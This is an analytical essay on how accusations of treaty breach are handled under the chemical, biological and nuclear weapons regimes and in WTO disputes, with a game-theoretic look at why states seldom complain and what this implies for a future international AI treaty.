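Since 2022 Ukraine has accused Russian troops of using riot-control agents such as tear gas on the battlefield, which the convention forbids. OPCW experts have visited Ukraine at its request, and laboratories have confirmed riot-control agents in samples from the front. In November 2026 Ukraine published an investigation that blamed Russia. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain called for the OPCW itself to identify those responsible. Russia denies the accusations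 and has made similar ones against Ukraine.

In all three cases, the evidence was in a country that wanted an investigation, so Britain, Germany and Ukraine could invite experts without asking Russia. Attacks like these are much easier to investigate than a hidden stockpile, which leaves no victims abroad. A secret AI project would be about as hard to investigate as a hidden stockpile until something went wrong.

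The consequences for Russia inside the OPCW have been modest. It lost its seat on the Executive Council in 2023, when it received 65 of the 66 votes it needed. It has tried to return every year since, and its support fell in each of the last two elections. In November 2026 it got 46 votes, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*. Because an election requires no finding of non-compliance, governments can use it to punish a state that they could never get a court or council to condemn, but also one that they merely dislike.

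### The treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has 189 parties but no independent body to check whether they comply (Prior 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). Under Article V, parties promise to consult each other about problems. Later conferences gave any party the right to call a formal meeting of all the others. Under Article VI, a party that finds another in breach may complain to the UN Security Council and must supply its evidence. The Council can then investigate, and all parties have promised to cooperate.

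A chemical weapons challenge inspection goes ahead unless 31 of 41 members vote to stop it. But a biological weapons investigation needs the votes of nine of the Security Council's 15 members, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) can veto it. A complaint against one of the five, or against a close ally, therefore has little chance of being investigated.

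The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States asked for an explanation, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States never took the case to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, that the military had caused the outbreak.

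**Cuba's complaint** was the first to lead to a formal meeting. On 21 October 1996, a crop-spraying aircraft belonging to the US State Department flew over Cuba with permission, and the crew of a Cuban airliner saw it release some kind of mist. Two months later, farmers in the area found *Thrips palmi*, a crop-destroying insect that Cuba said was new to the island. Cuba accused the United States of dropping the insects. The United States replied that the pilot had released smoke so that the airliner would see the plane.

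At Cuba's request, the parties met in Geneva in August 1997 under a British chairman, Ian Soutar. They heard both sides but did not vote. About a dozen governments later sent written comments, and most of them saw no proven link between the flight and the insects. In December Soutar reported that it had not been possible to reach a definite conclusion, partly because the subject was technically complex and too much time had passed. The parties had first met ten months after the flight, and they had no inspectors to examine the fields or the aircraft.

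**Russia's complaint**, made after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, was that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine were developing biological weapons. The United States and Ukraine answered that these were public health laboratories, funded by a long-standing programme to make dangerous germs in former Soviet countries more secure. Russia called a formal meeting, held that August and September. Decisions required consensus among the participants, who included Russia and both states it accused, and they agreed only on a record of their positions.

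Russia then became the first state to use Article VI, asking the Security Council to set up a commission of inquiry made up of the Council's 15 members. On 2 November 2022 only Russia and China voted in favour. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal was seven votes short, so it would have failed even without a veto. Several governments that did not support it said Russia had produced no credible evidence.

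Russia's accusation, which served to justify a war, was almost certainly false, but the procedure did not establish this. Because no independent inspectors examined the laboratories, Russia could keep repeating its claim and say that the West had blocked an inquiry. Inspections can therefore also benefit a falsely accused state.

### Talks on a compliance mechanism

Governments have tried once to add inspections to the BWC, negotiating for six years over a protocol that would have included visits and investigations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the measures would not catch cheats and would put the secrets of its drug companies and biodefence laboratories at risk. Biology is harder to police than chemistry in one respect, because a weapons programme can start from a small sample and grow what it needs. The equipment used to grow it can also make vaccines.

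Serious talks on compliance resumed after December 2022, when the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen it. The group's subjects include verification, scientific advice and help for poorer countries. It decides by consensus, so a single government can block a result. In December 2024 the parties came close to creating two new bodies, one for scientific advice and one for cooperation, but failed to reach consensus. Even that proposal would have postponed the main decisions on verification.

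In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI verification system that everyone could trust. This was a marked change from the American position of 2001, but the speech did not explain how the system would work or who would run it. The working group met in August and December 2025. In November 2026 the convention still had no inspection body.

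Meanwhile, the agenda is growing. Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that new measures must also cover attacks on agriculture and equipment, and threats that AI makes possible. Her case is good, but each addition gives governments something more to disagree about.

For now, the main independent way to investigate a suspected biological attack is through the UN Secretary-General, who can send experts at the request of any UN member. The UN used this mechanism in Syria in 2013. It covers only the use of weapons, so it cannot be used to look for a hidden laboratory. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026) that Russia, China and 16 other countries asked the Secretary-General in October 2026 to organise a review of the mechanism's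 rules, which date from 1989. A review could improve the rules, but it could also give governments that dislike such investigations a chance to make them harder to start.

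## How have accusations of breach been handled under the nuclear treaties?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 lets five countries (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other parties to acquire them. It has no procedure for one party to complain about another. Instead, every party without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, check that it isn't making any. A government that suspects another can pass its information to the agency, whose inspectors then investigate under the agency's authority.

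Governments have used this route much more often than they have requested inspections under the chemical weapons treaty. Since 1991 the agency's 35-state Board of Governors has made seven findings of non-compliance about six countries. The findings have generally proved sound. Getting a country to comply afterwards has been much harder, and Iran's case has led to war.

### How a suspicion reaches the Security Council

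Each party without nuclear weapons signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The state declares all its nuclear material, mainly uranium and plutonium, and inspectors check the declaration by measuring the material, taking samples and reading facility records. If the agency needs more information, it can ask for a special inspection, which may cover places the state never declared.

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's statute, inspectors who find a breach report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds non-compliance, it must call on the state to remedy the breach and must report the matter to all the agency's members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The Board can make this finding by a simple majority of the votes cast, and no member has a veto. The Board can cut off the agency's technical help, and the full membership can suspend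 a persistent offender's rights by a two-thirds vote. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

In practice the Board has a lot of discretion. The statute does not define non-compliance or set a deadline for reporting it. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, and the Board expressed concern but made no finding of non-compliance. Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert!*, concluded that no case by then had followed the straightforward path in the statute, and that every one had caused political controversy. He thought this inevitable, since the governments on the Board have different interests and allegiances.

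The standard of proof is unusually favourable to the inspectors. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the Board may report a state when inspectors cannot confirm that all its nuclear material has stayed out of weapons. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, explains that the negotiators wanted a realistic test because inspectors were unlikely to find a bomb. He adds that the inspectors' uncertainty is not enough by itself. The evidence should make diversion more likely than not, and the agency should seriously investigate any reasonable explanation. But a state that denies inspectors access to a building cannot use the lack of findings there as a defence.

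### Satellite pictures of North Korea

The statute asks each member to give the agency any information the member thinks would be helpful, so governments can pass on intelligence without making a public accusation. North Korea was the most important early test case.

American satellites had monitored the Yongbyon nuclear site for decades, and in 1980 one detected the foundations of a new reactor (Brookings, 2016). North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement did not take effect until April 1992. It then declared that it had extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) describes how inspectors' samples contradicted this account from July 1992 onward. The plutonium and the leftover waste did not match each other, or the history of the fuel they had supposedly come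 from. North Korea might have had anything from grams to kilograms of undeclared plutonium.

The United States then gave the agency satellite images of two structures missing from the declaration. According to an account on a UN website, both were of a type normally used to store nuclear waste, and the North Koreans had planted trees to disguise them. Samples of the waste could have shown how much plutonium the country had really made. Agency officials had briefly visited one of the sites in September 1992 and seen what looked like a one-storey building under military control. Later information indicated that it had another floor below ground.

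North Korea refused a second visit, arguing that the sites were military and that the agency had relied on "information from a third party", meaning American intelligence. The agency replied that its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore what it knew about the two sites. This was a good answer because, although the American pictures suggested where to look, the inspectors had an independent reason for looking.

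On 9 February 1993 the Director General, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection. Agency staff showed the Board the satellite images. According to a recollection published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, they showed the waste area first in the open, then under earth and grass, and finally with trees on top. The Board backed Blix on 25 February. On 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty, which takes three months. On 1 April, only nine months after the first suspicious samples, the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.

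The Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. According to the anti-nuclear group WISE International, North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect. It still kept inspectors out of the two sites. In 1994, after a visit by former President Jimmy Carter, it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. That deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea left the treaty the next year and tested its first bomb in 2006. The agency had caught it cheating early, and direct bargaining with Washington then delayed its weapons program by some years.

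Intelligence from governments can also be false. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States gave the agency documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. The agency's experts found that the documents were forged, and its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported this to the Security Council on 7 March. A body that only forwarded its members' accusations would not have caught the forgery.

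### Iran's hidden sites

In 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an Iranian opposition group, exposed secret nuclear facilities. Inspections followed, and the agency found that Iran had broken its obligations (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The Board did not formally find non-compliance until September 2005, because Britain, France and Germany were trying to negotiate a solution. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council ordered Iran to stop certain nuclear work and, when Iran refused, imposed several rounds of sanctions, with Russia and China voting in favour.

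In 2015 Iran agreed with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, Germany and the European Union to accept strict limits on its nuclear activities and closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019.

Israel supplied the next important lead. In 2018 its agents stole an archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly about a second warehouse, in the Turquzabad district. Inspectors took samples there in 2019, after the contents had been removed, and found particles of processed uranium that Iran had never declared. Iran called the Israeli documents forgeries but could not explain the particles, which came from the agency's own samples.

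Israel has never joined the NPT, so it would have had no right to make a complaint if the treaty had relied on complaints between its parties. But Israel is a member of the IAEA, and any member can supply information. The drafters of an AI treaty may want to let non-parties supply information too, since some governments with good intelligence might stay outside the treaty.

### What followed the seven findings

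| Country and date of finding | What lay behind it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Inspectors uncovered a secret weapons programme after the Gulf War | Inspectors with a Security Council mandate dismantled the programme. Sanctions continued until a US-led coalition invaded in 2003 |
| Romania, 1992 | A new government disclosed that its communist predecessor had secretly extracted plutonium | No penalty |
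| North Korea, 1993 | Undeclared plutonium and a refused special inspection | A freeze in 1994, withdrawal in 2003, a nuclear test and UN sanctions in 2006 |
| Libya, 2004 | Libya gave up a secret programme after talks with Britain and the United States | Removal of the equipment, and no penalty |
| Iran, 2005 | Nearly two decades of undeclared nuclear work | UN sanctions from 2006 and the deal of 2015 |
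| Syria, 2011 | A probable secret reactor, which Israel had bombed in 2007 | The Security Council took no action |
| Iran, 2025 | Unexplained uranium at undeclared sites | Described below |

Romania and Libya were the two easy cases, because their governments had decided to admit the breaches before the Board voted. Among the others, the first finding against Iran probably achieved the most, because the permanent members of the Security Council agreed at the time that Iran's programme was a problem. They disagreed about Syria, and Russia and China voted against even reporting it to the Council.

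### Iran in June 2025

By 2025 Iran had failed for six years to account for the uranium traces. On 12 June the Board voted on a resolution drafted by the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Nineteen members voted for it, China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against, and 11 abstained, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025).

The resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), concerned old activities more than new ones. It noted the Director General's conclusion that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and work at three sites that had been part of a secret programme, which ran until the early 2000s. The agency could not tell whether the material was still hidden. The Board found that Iran's failure to cooperate amounted to non-compliance, and that the agency could not verify that Iran had not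 diverted nuclear material to weapons.

The Board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council. In a statement the UK government published as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the four sponsors later explained that they had wanted to give Iran time to change course. Iran reacted to the vote by announcing that it would open another enrichment plant.

Israel began bombing Iran the next day, 13 June, and attacked several nuclear sites. The United States bombed three on 22 June, and a ceasefire took hold on 24 June. Iranian officials accused the agency of giving the attackers a pretext. No public evidence shows that the vote caused the strikes, and Netanyahu said that in November 2024 he had ordered preparations for an attack. By the end of June the agency had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with it.

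### The snapback

UN sanctions returned that September through the "snapback" clause of Resolution 2231, with which the Security Council had endorsed the 2015 deal. Russia or China could normally have protected Iran by vetoing new sanctions, so the drafters made the return of the old ones automatic. Any state taking part in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be a serious failure to carry it out. The old sanctions would then come back unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted, and any permanent member that wanted them back could veto that resolution.

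The United States tried to use the clause in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members objected, mostly because they thought the United States was no longer a participant, and the Council took no action. Britain, France and Germany, which had never left the deal, gave notice on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the clause was due to expire. They had offered to wait if Iran resumed talks with the United States, let inspectors back in and accounted for its enriched uranium.

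On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria supported it, nine members opposed it and two abstained. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which also got four votes. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time.

Russia and China argued that the notice was invalid because the three European states had not completed the 2015 deal's own dispute procedure, which involved talks among officials and then ministers. They also argued that a state that has broken an agreement cannot claim rights under it. The Europeans had kept some of their own sanctions past October 2023, when they were due to lift them. In Russia's and China's view, the whole crisis had begun with the American withdrawal.

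The Europeans replied that they had started the dispute procedure in January 2020 and spent years trying to settle the matter. They said they had kept their sanctions only because Iran was already far over the enrichment limits. The wording of Resolution 2231 favours them, since it requires only that a participant *believe* there has been a serious failure. The argument that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves is stronger, but no court had jurisdiction to rule on it.

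The two sides still disagree about whether UN sanctions on Iran are back in force. In October 2025 Iran, Russia and China told the UN that Resolution 2231 had expired, along with all its restrictions. A month later Britain's ambassador told the Board that the Council had reimposed six resolutions on Iran (Kitsell (2025), in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*). The clause therefore kept Russia and China from blocking the return of sanctions, but could not make them apply the sanctions. The permanent members had also accepted this limit on the veto in advance, for a deal about another country. Persuading them to accept one for their own conduct would be much harder.

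### How matters stand in late 2026

In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections. On 20 November the IAEA Board voted 19 to three, with 12 abstentions, to demand full compliance, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day. A new war began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear facilities were attacked again.

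In June 2026 the Board voted 21 to three, with ten abstentions, to tell Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it, according to AP's *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). On 9 September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, 15 months after the finding of non-compliance. Twenty-three members voted in favour, Russia, China and Niger voted against, and eight abstained. The Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China consider that the decision "lacks a legal basis", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

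The most urgent question now is what has happened to Iran's enriched uranium. The IAEA estimates that before the strikes Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from the roughly 90 per cent that weapons need. That would be enough for ten bombs if enriched further. The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms are still at one site (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*), but it has not been able to check. In the quarter before the Board's November meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. On 13 November the agency reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

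Iran says inspections cannot resume while it faces military attack. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, argued that holding Iran responsible reverses cause and effect, according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany answered that there is no technical obstacle and that inspectors have long been ready to return (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

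Iran has a real safety problem. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that American aircraft struck an Iranian missile site in the week the Board met. Iran may also fear that telling inspectors where the uranium is would help its enemies find it. But its safeguards agreement does not let it suspend inspections, and the danger does not explain why it failed to answer the agency's questions in the six years before the first strike. President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. The Director General, Rafael Grossi, has proposed that inspectors return in small steps.

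### Armed force and the inspectors

A finding of non-compliance gives no state a right to attack. The UN Charter allows force only with the Security Council's authorisation or in self-defence against an armed attack. Israel and the United States said they were acting in self-defence in June 2025, but many international lawyers rejected this claim because Iran was not about to attack anyone with a nuclear weapon. On the first day of the strikes, Grossi reminded the Board that attacking peaceful nuclear facilities violates international law under the agency's resolutions (IAEA, 2025).

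Governments have used force both with and without a finding of breach. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor that was under IAEA safeguards, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. In 2007 Israel destroyed the building in Syria without first telling the agency what it suspected. Syria cleared away the rubble before inspectors arrived in 2008, so they had to work from satellite images and traces of uranium. The Board did not make a finding until 2011. A government that trusts its own intelligence may prefer to bomb a site, especially if it expects a slow investigation or a veto.

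The 2003 invasion of Iraq is the worst precedent for enforcing such a treaty by force. The 1991 finding against Iraq was correct, but inspectors had dismantled the programme by the late 1990s. Two weeks before the invasion, ElBaradei reported no evidence that Iraq had revived it. The invading governments preferred their own assessment, but searches after the war confirmed the inspectors'.

The strikes on Iran hit a programme that certainly existed, and destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Before the strikes, the agency's inspectors could measure the uranium stock to a tenth of a kilogram. Afterwards, the agency no longer knew where the uranium was. Some drafts of an AI treaty also allow force as a last resort. The loss of knowledge could be worse in that case, because bombing a data centre would not destroy copies of a model kept elsewhere.

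### Inspections under the test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which forbids all nuclear explosions, would give its parties a more direct role. A worldwide network of stations monitors for shock waves from explosions and for radioactive gases in the air. Any party could request an on-site inspection based on the network's data or its own "national technical means", such as satellites and other remote sensing. The treaty excludes information from spies.

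The treaty's 51-member Executive Council would have 96 hours to decide on the request. An inspection would need 30 votes in favour, whereas a chemical weapons inspection goes ahead unless the council overseeing that treaty stops it. China had wanted a two-thirds majority and the United States an easier test, and they compromised on 30. The request would fail if 22 members abstained or stayed away, so friendly states could protect the accused state without openly defending it.

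No government has been able to request an inspection under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, because the treaty is not in force. All of 44 listed countries with nuclear technology must ratify it first, and the United States, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Iran, Israel and Egypt have not done so. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's monitoring stations already work and detected all six of North Korea's announced tests, but they can miss very small explosions. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably carrying out such tests. Russia denied it, and no government could request an inspection to check.

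## Why do states seldom complain, and whom do they accuse when they do?

Under the treaties described so far, governments have seldom complained about one another, and when they have, they have mostly accused a neighbour or an enemy. One explanation is free-riding, which means enjoying a benefit while leaving others to provide it. If Arden complains about Doria's virus, all the other parties become safer, but only Arden has to pay the lawyers and put up with Doria's anger. Every party, including Arden, would therefore rather leave the complaint to someone else.

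### The volunteer's dilemma

Diekmann (1985) modelled this problem as a simple game in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. Any member of a group can produce something that benefits everyone, but anyone who does so gains less than those who don't. If nobody volunteers, they all lose. Diekmann compared the game to emergencies in which each bystander feels less responsible for helping because others are present.

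Suppose that N parties to a treaty learn of a breach. A party that complains loses c, but if at least one complains, every party gains b, which is larger than c. The parties decide simultaneously, without consulting one another. If exactly one complains, none has a reason to change its choice, but each would prefer that another party complain instead. When nothing singles out one party to complain, game theorists usually look for a solution in which all parties behave alike. *Let George Do It* points out that this game has only one such solution, in which each party complains with the same probability.

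That probability follows from comparing the two choices. A party that complains gets b − c for certain. A party that keeps quiet gets b if at least one of the other N − 1 parties complains. If each party keeps quiet with probability q, the chance of that is 1 − q^(N−1). A party will leave its decision to chance only if both choices are worth the same to it:

b − c = b × (1 − q^(N−1))

This gives q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)). The probability that all N parties keep quiet is q^N, or (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). The table gives this probability for a complaint whose burden (c) is half its benefit to each party (b), and for one whose burden is a thousandth of that benefit.

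| Number of parties | Each party complains (c/b = 0.5) | Nobody complains (c/b = 0.5) | Each party complains (c/b = 0.001) | Nobody complains (c/b = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 99.9% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% | 54% | 0.05% |
| 190 | 0.4% | 50% | 4% | 0.1% |

In a volunteer's dilemma, adding parties to a treaty makes it more likely that nobody complains, but the chance of that never rises above c/b, where c is what a party loses by complaining and b is what it gains if anyone complains. With 190 parties and c a thousandth of b, each party would complain only about one time in 28, yet somebody almost always would. *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* (2009), an article in evolutionary biology, concludes that, in general, greater damage from inaction makes it more likely that someone acts.

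If governments believed that a forbidden AI project threatened their survival, free-riding alone should therefore not keep them all quiet. But b depends on both how bad the harm would be and how likely a complaint is to prevent it. Suppose a catastrophe would harm a government a thousand times as much as complaining would. If the government thinks its complaint has a one in 500 chance of averting the catastrophe, the expected benefit is only twice the harm from complaining, and with 190 parties the chance that nobody complains is back to about half. Below one chance in 1,000, complaining isn't worthwhile even for a government that knows nobody else will act.

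A government may doubt that the project exists, that the system would be dangerous, or that the accused state would stop. All three doubts reduce b. Doubt about the outcome can keep governments from complaining even when the facts are clear and the harm is great. Many governments were convinced that Syria had kept chemical weapons, but no government asked for a challenge inspection, partly because they expected it to fail.

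The model assumes that complaining brings every party the same burden and benefit, but a neighbour usually has more to lose from a breach than a distant state, which makes it the obvious volunteer. This fits the environmental record, where eleven of the twelve complaints in one count were between neighbours. A neighbour may also have the most to fear from the accused state, as Bangladesh did when The Gambia sued Myanmar.

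The assumption that the parties decide at the same moment is also unrealistic, because governments can see whether anyone has complained yet. Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed a version in which players observe each other and decide how long to wait in the hope that someone else will go first. Free-riding then delays complaints as well as preventing them. A late complaint can still do some good against a trade barrier, but might not against a dangerous AI system.

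Governments can also share the burden of complaining, as Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands did when they complained about Greece, although somebody still has to organise the group. If the burden on each complainant falls fast enough as others join, having more parties to a treaty can even make a complaint more likely.

### Who notices the breach?

The volunteer's dilemma assumes that the parties already know of the breach. Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, asked how they would find out. Dai argued that this depends on whether the victims can easily tell that they have been harmed and by whom, and on whether their government wants to protect them.

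| | Victims can easily detect the breach | Victims cannot easily detect it |
|---|---|---|
| **Their government wants to protect them** | Victims tell their government, which complains. Example: trade | The treaty's own organisation monitors the parties. Example: the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| **Their government does not** | Victims and campaign groups expose the breach. Example: human rights | Campaign groups do most of the work. Example: many environmental treaties |

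Complaint procedures suit trade particularly well. An exporter knows at once when a foreign customs office turns away its goods, and can usually find out which rule the office applied. The exporter's government wants the sales and the tax revenue, so it has a reason to take up the case. The treaty organisation needs no inspectors, because companies monitor compliance in the course of their business.

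A secret weapons programme harms nobody until someone uses the weapons. Dai calls such harm latent, and gives the depletion of the ozone layer as another example. Victims of latent harm have nothing to report, so states must watch one another or pay an organisation to do it. Dai argues that paying an organisation is more efficient when a treaty has many parties.

A forbidden AI training run would be in the same category as the weapons programme. It would harm nobody outside the data centre until the system was in use or out of control, and by then it might be hard to tell where the system came from. Other governments would want to protect their own people from it, but those people couldn't warn them. On Dai's theory, a treaty on such projects needs monitoring by its own organisation, and a right to complain would be a poor substitute.

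A few states may care enough about compliance to pay for monitoring even if everyone else free-rides, which would partly solve the problem. Dai mentions this possibility for the funding of treaty organisations, and it also describes American satellite surveillance of North Korea fairly well. If a system depends on such states, they will probably look hardest where they expect to find violations, and seldom at themselves.

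Dai also warns against copying a monitoring system from one treaty to another without checking who has a reason to make it work. Dai was addressing people who wanted nuclear-style inspections for environmental treaties, but the warning applies equally to copying the procedure of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which oversees the main rules of world trade, into a treaty on AI.

### The evidence from trade

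The WTO is the best place to test these ideas, because its members have brought more than 600 disputes since it opened in 1995. Its rules also let a member complain without having suffered harm. The leading case is *EC–Bananas III*, which the United States and four Latin American countries brought against European rules favouring bananas from former colonies. The Europeans objected that the United States grew hardly any bananas and exported none. In 1997 the WTO's Appellate Body held that no general rule required a complainant to have a "legal interest", and that members could largely judge for themselves whether a complaint would be worthwhile.

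The United States had a stake in the case, though, because American companies such as Chiquita traded Latin American bananas. The WTO offers little reward to a government that has no stake. If the losing member doesn't comply, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate with tariffs, but only up to the value of the harm it has suffered. A complainant that suffered no harm therefore has no way to enforce a ruling in its favor.

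The WTO's dispute system worked well for many years for complainants with a stake, because the loser couldn't block a ruling. A WTO ruling takes effect unless every member objects, including the winner. Under the earlier trade agreement, a ruling took effect only if every member accepted it, including the loser.

That protection broke down in December 2019. The United States, which accused the Appellate Body of exceeding its powers, had blocked the appointment of new judges until too few remained to hear a case. A member that loses can now appeal to a body that cannot sit, which leaves the ruling unresolved. The United States did this in January 2023 with rulings against its steel and aluminium tariffs. The European Union, China and several other members have agreed on a substitute appeal process for disputes among themselves, but the United States has not joined it.

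WTO members filed 39 new disputes in 2018 and only five in 2020. The pandemic and the unusual number of tariff disputes in 2018 explain part of the fall. The fall also fits the volunteer's dilemma, which predicts fewer complaints when a complaint is less likely to achieve anything.

The closest study of free-riding in the WTO is by the political scientists Leslie Johns and Krzysztof Pelc. They begin with two disputes between Canada and the United States. In 1998 the United States stopped Canadian trucks carrying cattle and pigs, and Canada complained after 15 days. It waited 4,025 days, or just over 11 years, to complain about American subsidies for corn. Only Canada would have complained about the trucks, but the subsidies harmed corn growers in many countries, any of which might have complained first.

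To see whether this was typical, Johns and Pelc (2017), in *Free-Riding on Enforcement in the WTO*, examined 360 disputes filed between 1995 and 2013. They measured how long each policy had been in force before a member challenged it, and how widely its effects were spread. For the second measure, they used the number of countries that exported the product, how the trade was divided among them, and whether the policy applied to all WTO members or only some.

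Policies aimed at some members lasted 779 days on average before a challenge, and those that applied to everyone lasted 1,034 days. In a statistical model that accounted for each country's litigation experience, policies that applied to everyone were challenged at a 39 per cent lower rate. A country complained sooner when more of its own trade was at stake, but later when more of other countries' trade was at stake. This delay is what one would expect if governments hope another country will pay to litigate.

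Johns and Pelc then looked at who won. If governments hesitate to bring complaints that would also benefit others, the ones they do bring should be strong. Complainants did win more often against policies that applied to everyone, in 58 per cent of disputes compared with 32 per cent for the rest. Johns and Pelc counted a win only when at least 90 per cent of the claims succeeded. They argue that the difference does not arise from judges favouring complaints about policies that harmed many countries, because governments would then have challenged such policies sooner, not later.

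This is good evidence that free-riding affects even the busiest complaint system. WTO rules make the problem worse, because a member that removes a trade barrier to settle a case must generally remove it for all members. Over 90 per cent of the disputes concerned trade from several countries, but fewer than 10 per cent had more than one complainant. However, the study covers only policies that somebody eventually challenged. According to Johns and Pelc, most trade lawyers would agree that most violations never lead to a complaint. Free-riding may explain some of those missing complaints too.

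It is less clear how far the result applies to a danger that threatens everyone. The study's main model divides a fixed amount of harm among the affected countries, so each has less reason to act as their number grows. In a catastrophe, each country would suffer the full effect however many others did too. In an alternative version of the model, Johns and Pelc kept each country's stake constant as they added countries. Each country still became less likely to complain, but it became more likely that at least one country would.

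That is the opposite of Diekmann's result. The results probably differ because Johns and Pelc let the domestic pressure on each government vary over time, so a larger group is more likely to include one government under strong pressure to act. If their version is closer to reality, a large membership would help an AI treaty, as long as the evidence reached more than a few members.

The study implies that a government can break the trade rules with less risk of a complaint by choosing a policy that harms many countries a little, because each will wait for the others to act. In an AI treaty, the breaches most likely to go unchallenged would be minor ones such as late reports and incomplete declarations, which make every party slightly less safe but give none of them much reason to complain.

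### What a complaint costs

An average WTO case costs the complainant a few million dollars in legal fees. The trade at stake is often worth tens of millions, but the offices that handle such cases are small. The Office of the United States Trade Representative, which negotiates and enforces trade agreements, spent about $45 million a year between 2002 and 2015. When Congress threatened to cut the office's budget in 2013, its chief litigator warned that it might be unable to start new cases. A poorer government might have no lawyers who specialise in WTO law.

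Damage to diplomatic relations is often a greater concern than the expense of a complaint. Officials at Japan's trade ministry told Johns and Pelc that the foreign ministry regularly stopped them from filing complaints against China because it feared worsening other conflicts. When Brazil challenged American cotton subsidies, Benin and Chad joined the case as third parties, but some other African cotton producers harmed by the subsidies were unwilling to join because they feared losing aid. The United States hesitated to join a Japanese case against a Canadian energy programme because doing so might have upset its relations with Canada.

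Sometimes a government benefits from another's efforts without any of these drawbacks. In 1994 the United States asked the European Union for help in negotiating with China over intellectual property, and the EU refused. When the Americans reached an agreement the next year, European negotiators hurried to China to make sure it covered the EU too.

*Fear of Crowds in WTO Disputes* (Johns and Pelc, 2013) notes that WTO members seldom join other members' cases as third parties, although joining costs almost nothing and admits them to private negotiations. Johns and Pelc argue that additional parties make a settlement less likely and a full legal fight more likely, so a government may serve its own interests by staying out. If so, having many supporters can also hurt a complainant that wants a quick deal.

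A trade complainant can estimate its chances in advance much more easily than a government that suspects a secret weapons programme. It usually objects to a published law or tariff, and the dispute is about whether the rules allow that policy. WTO judges find at least some violation in most of the cases they decide. A government that asks for a challenge inspection risks its reputation without knowing what inspectors will find.

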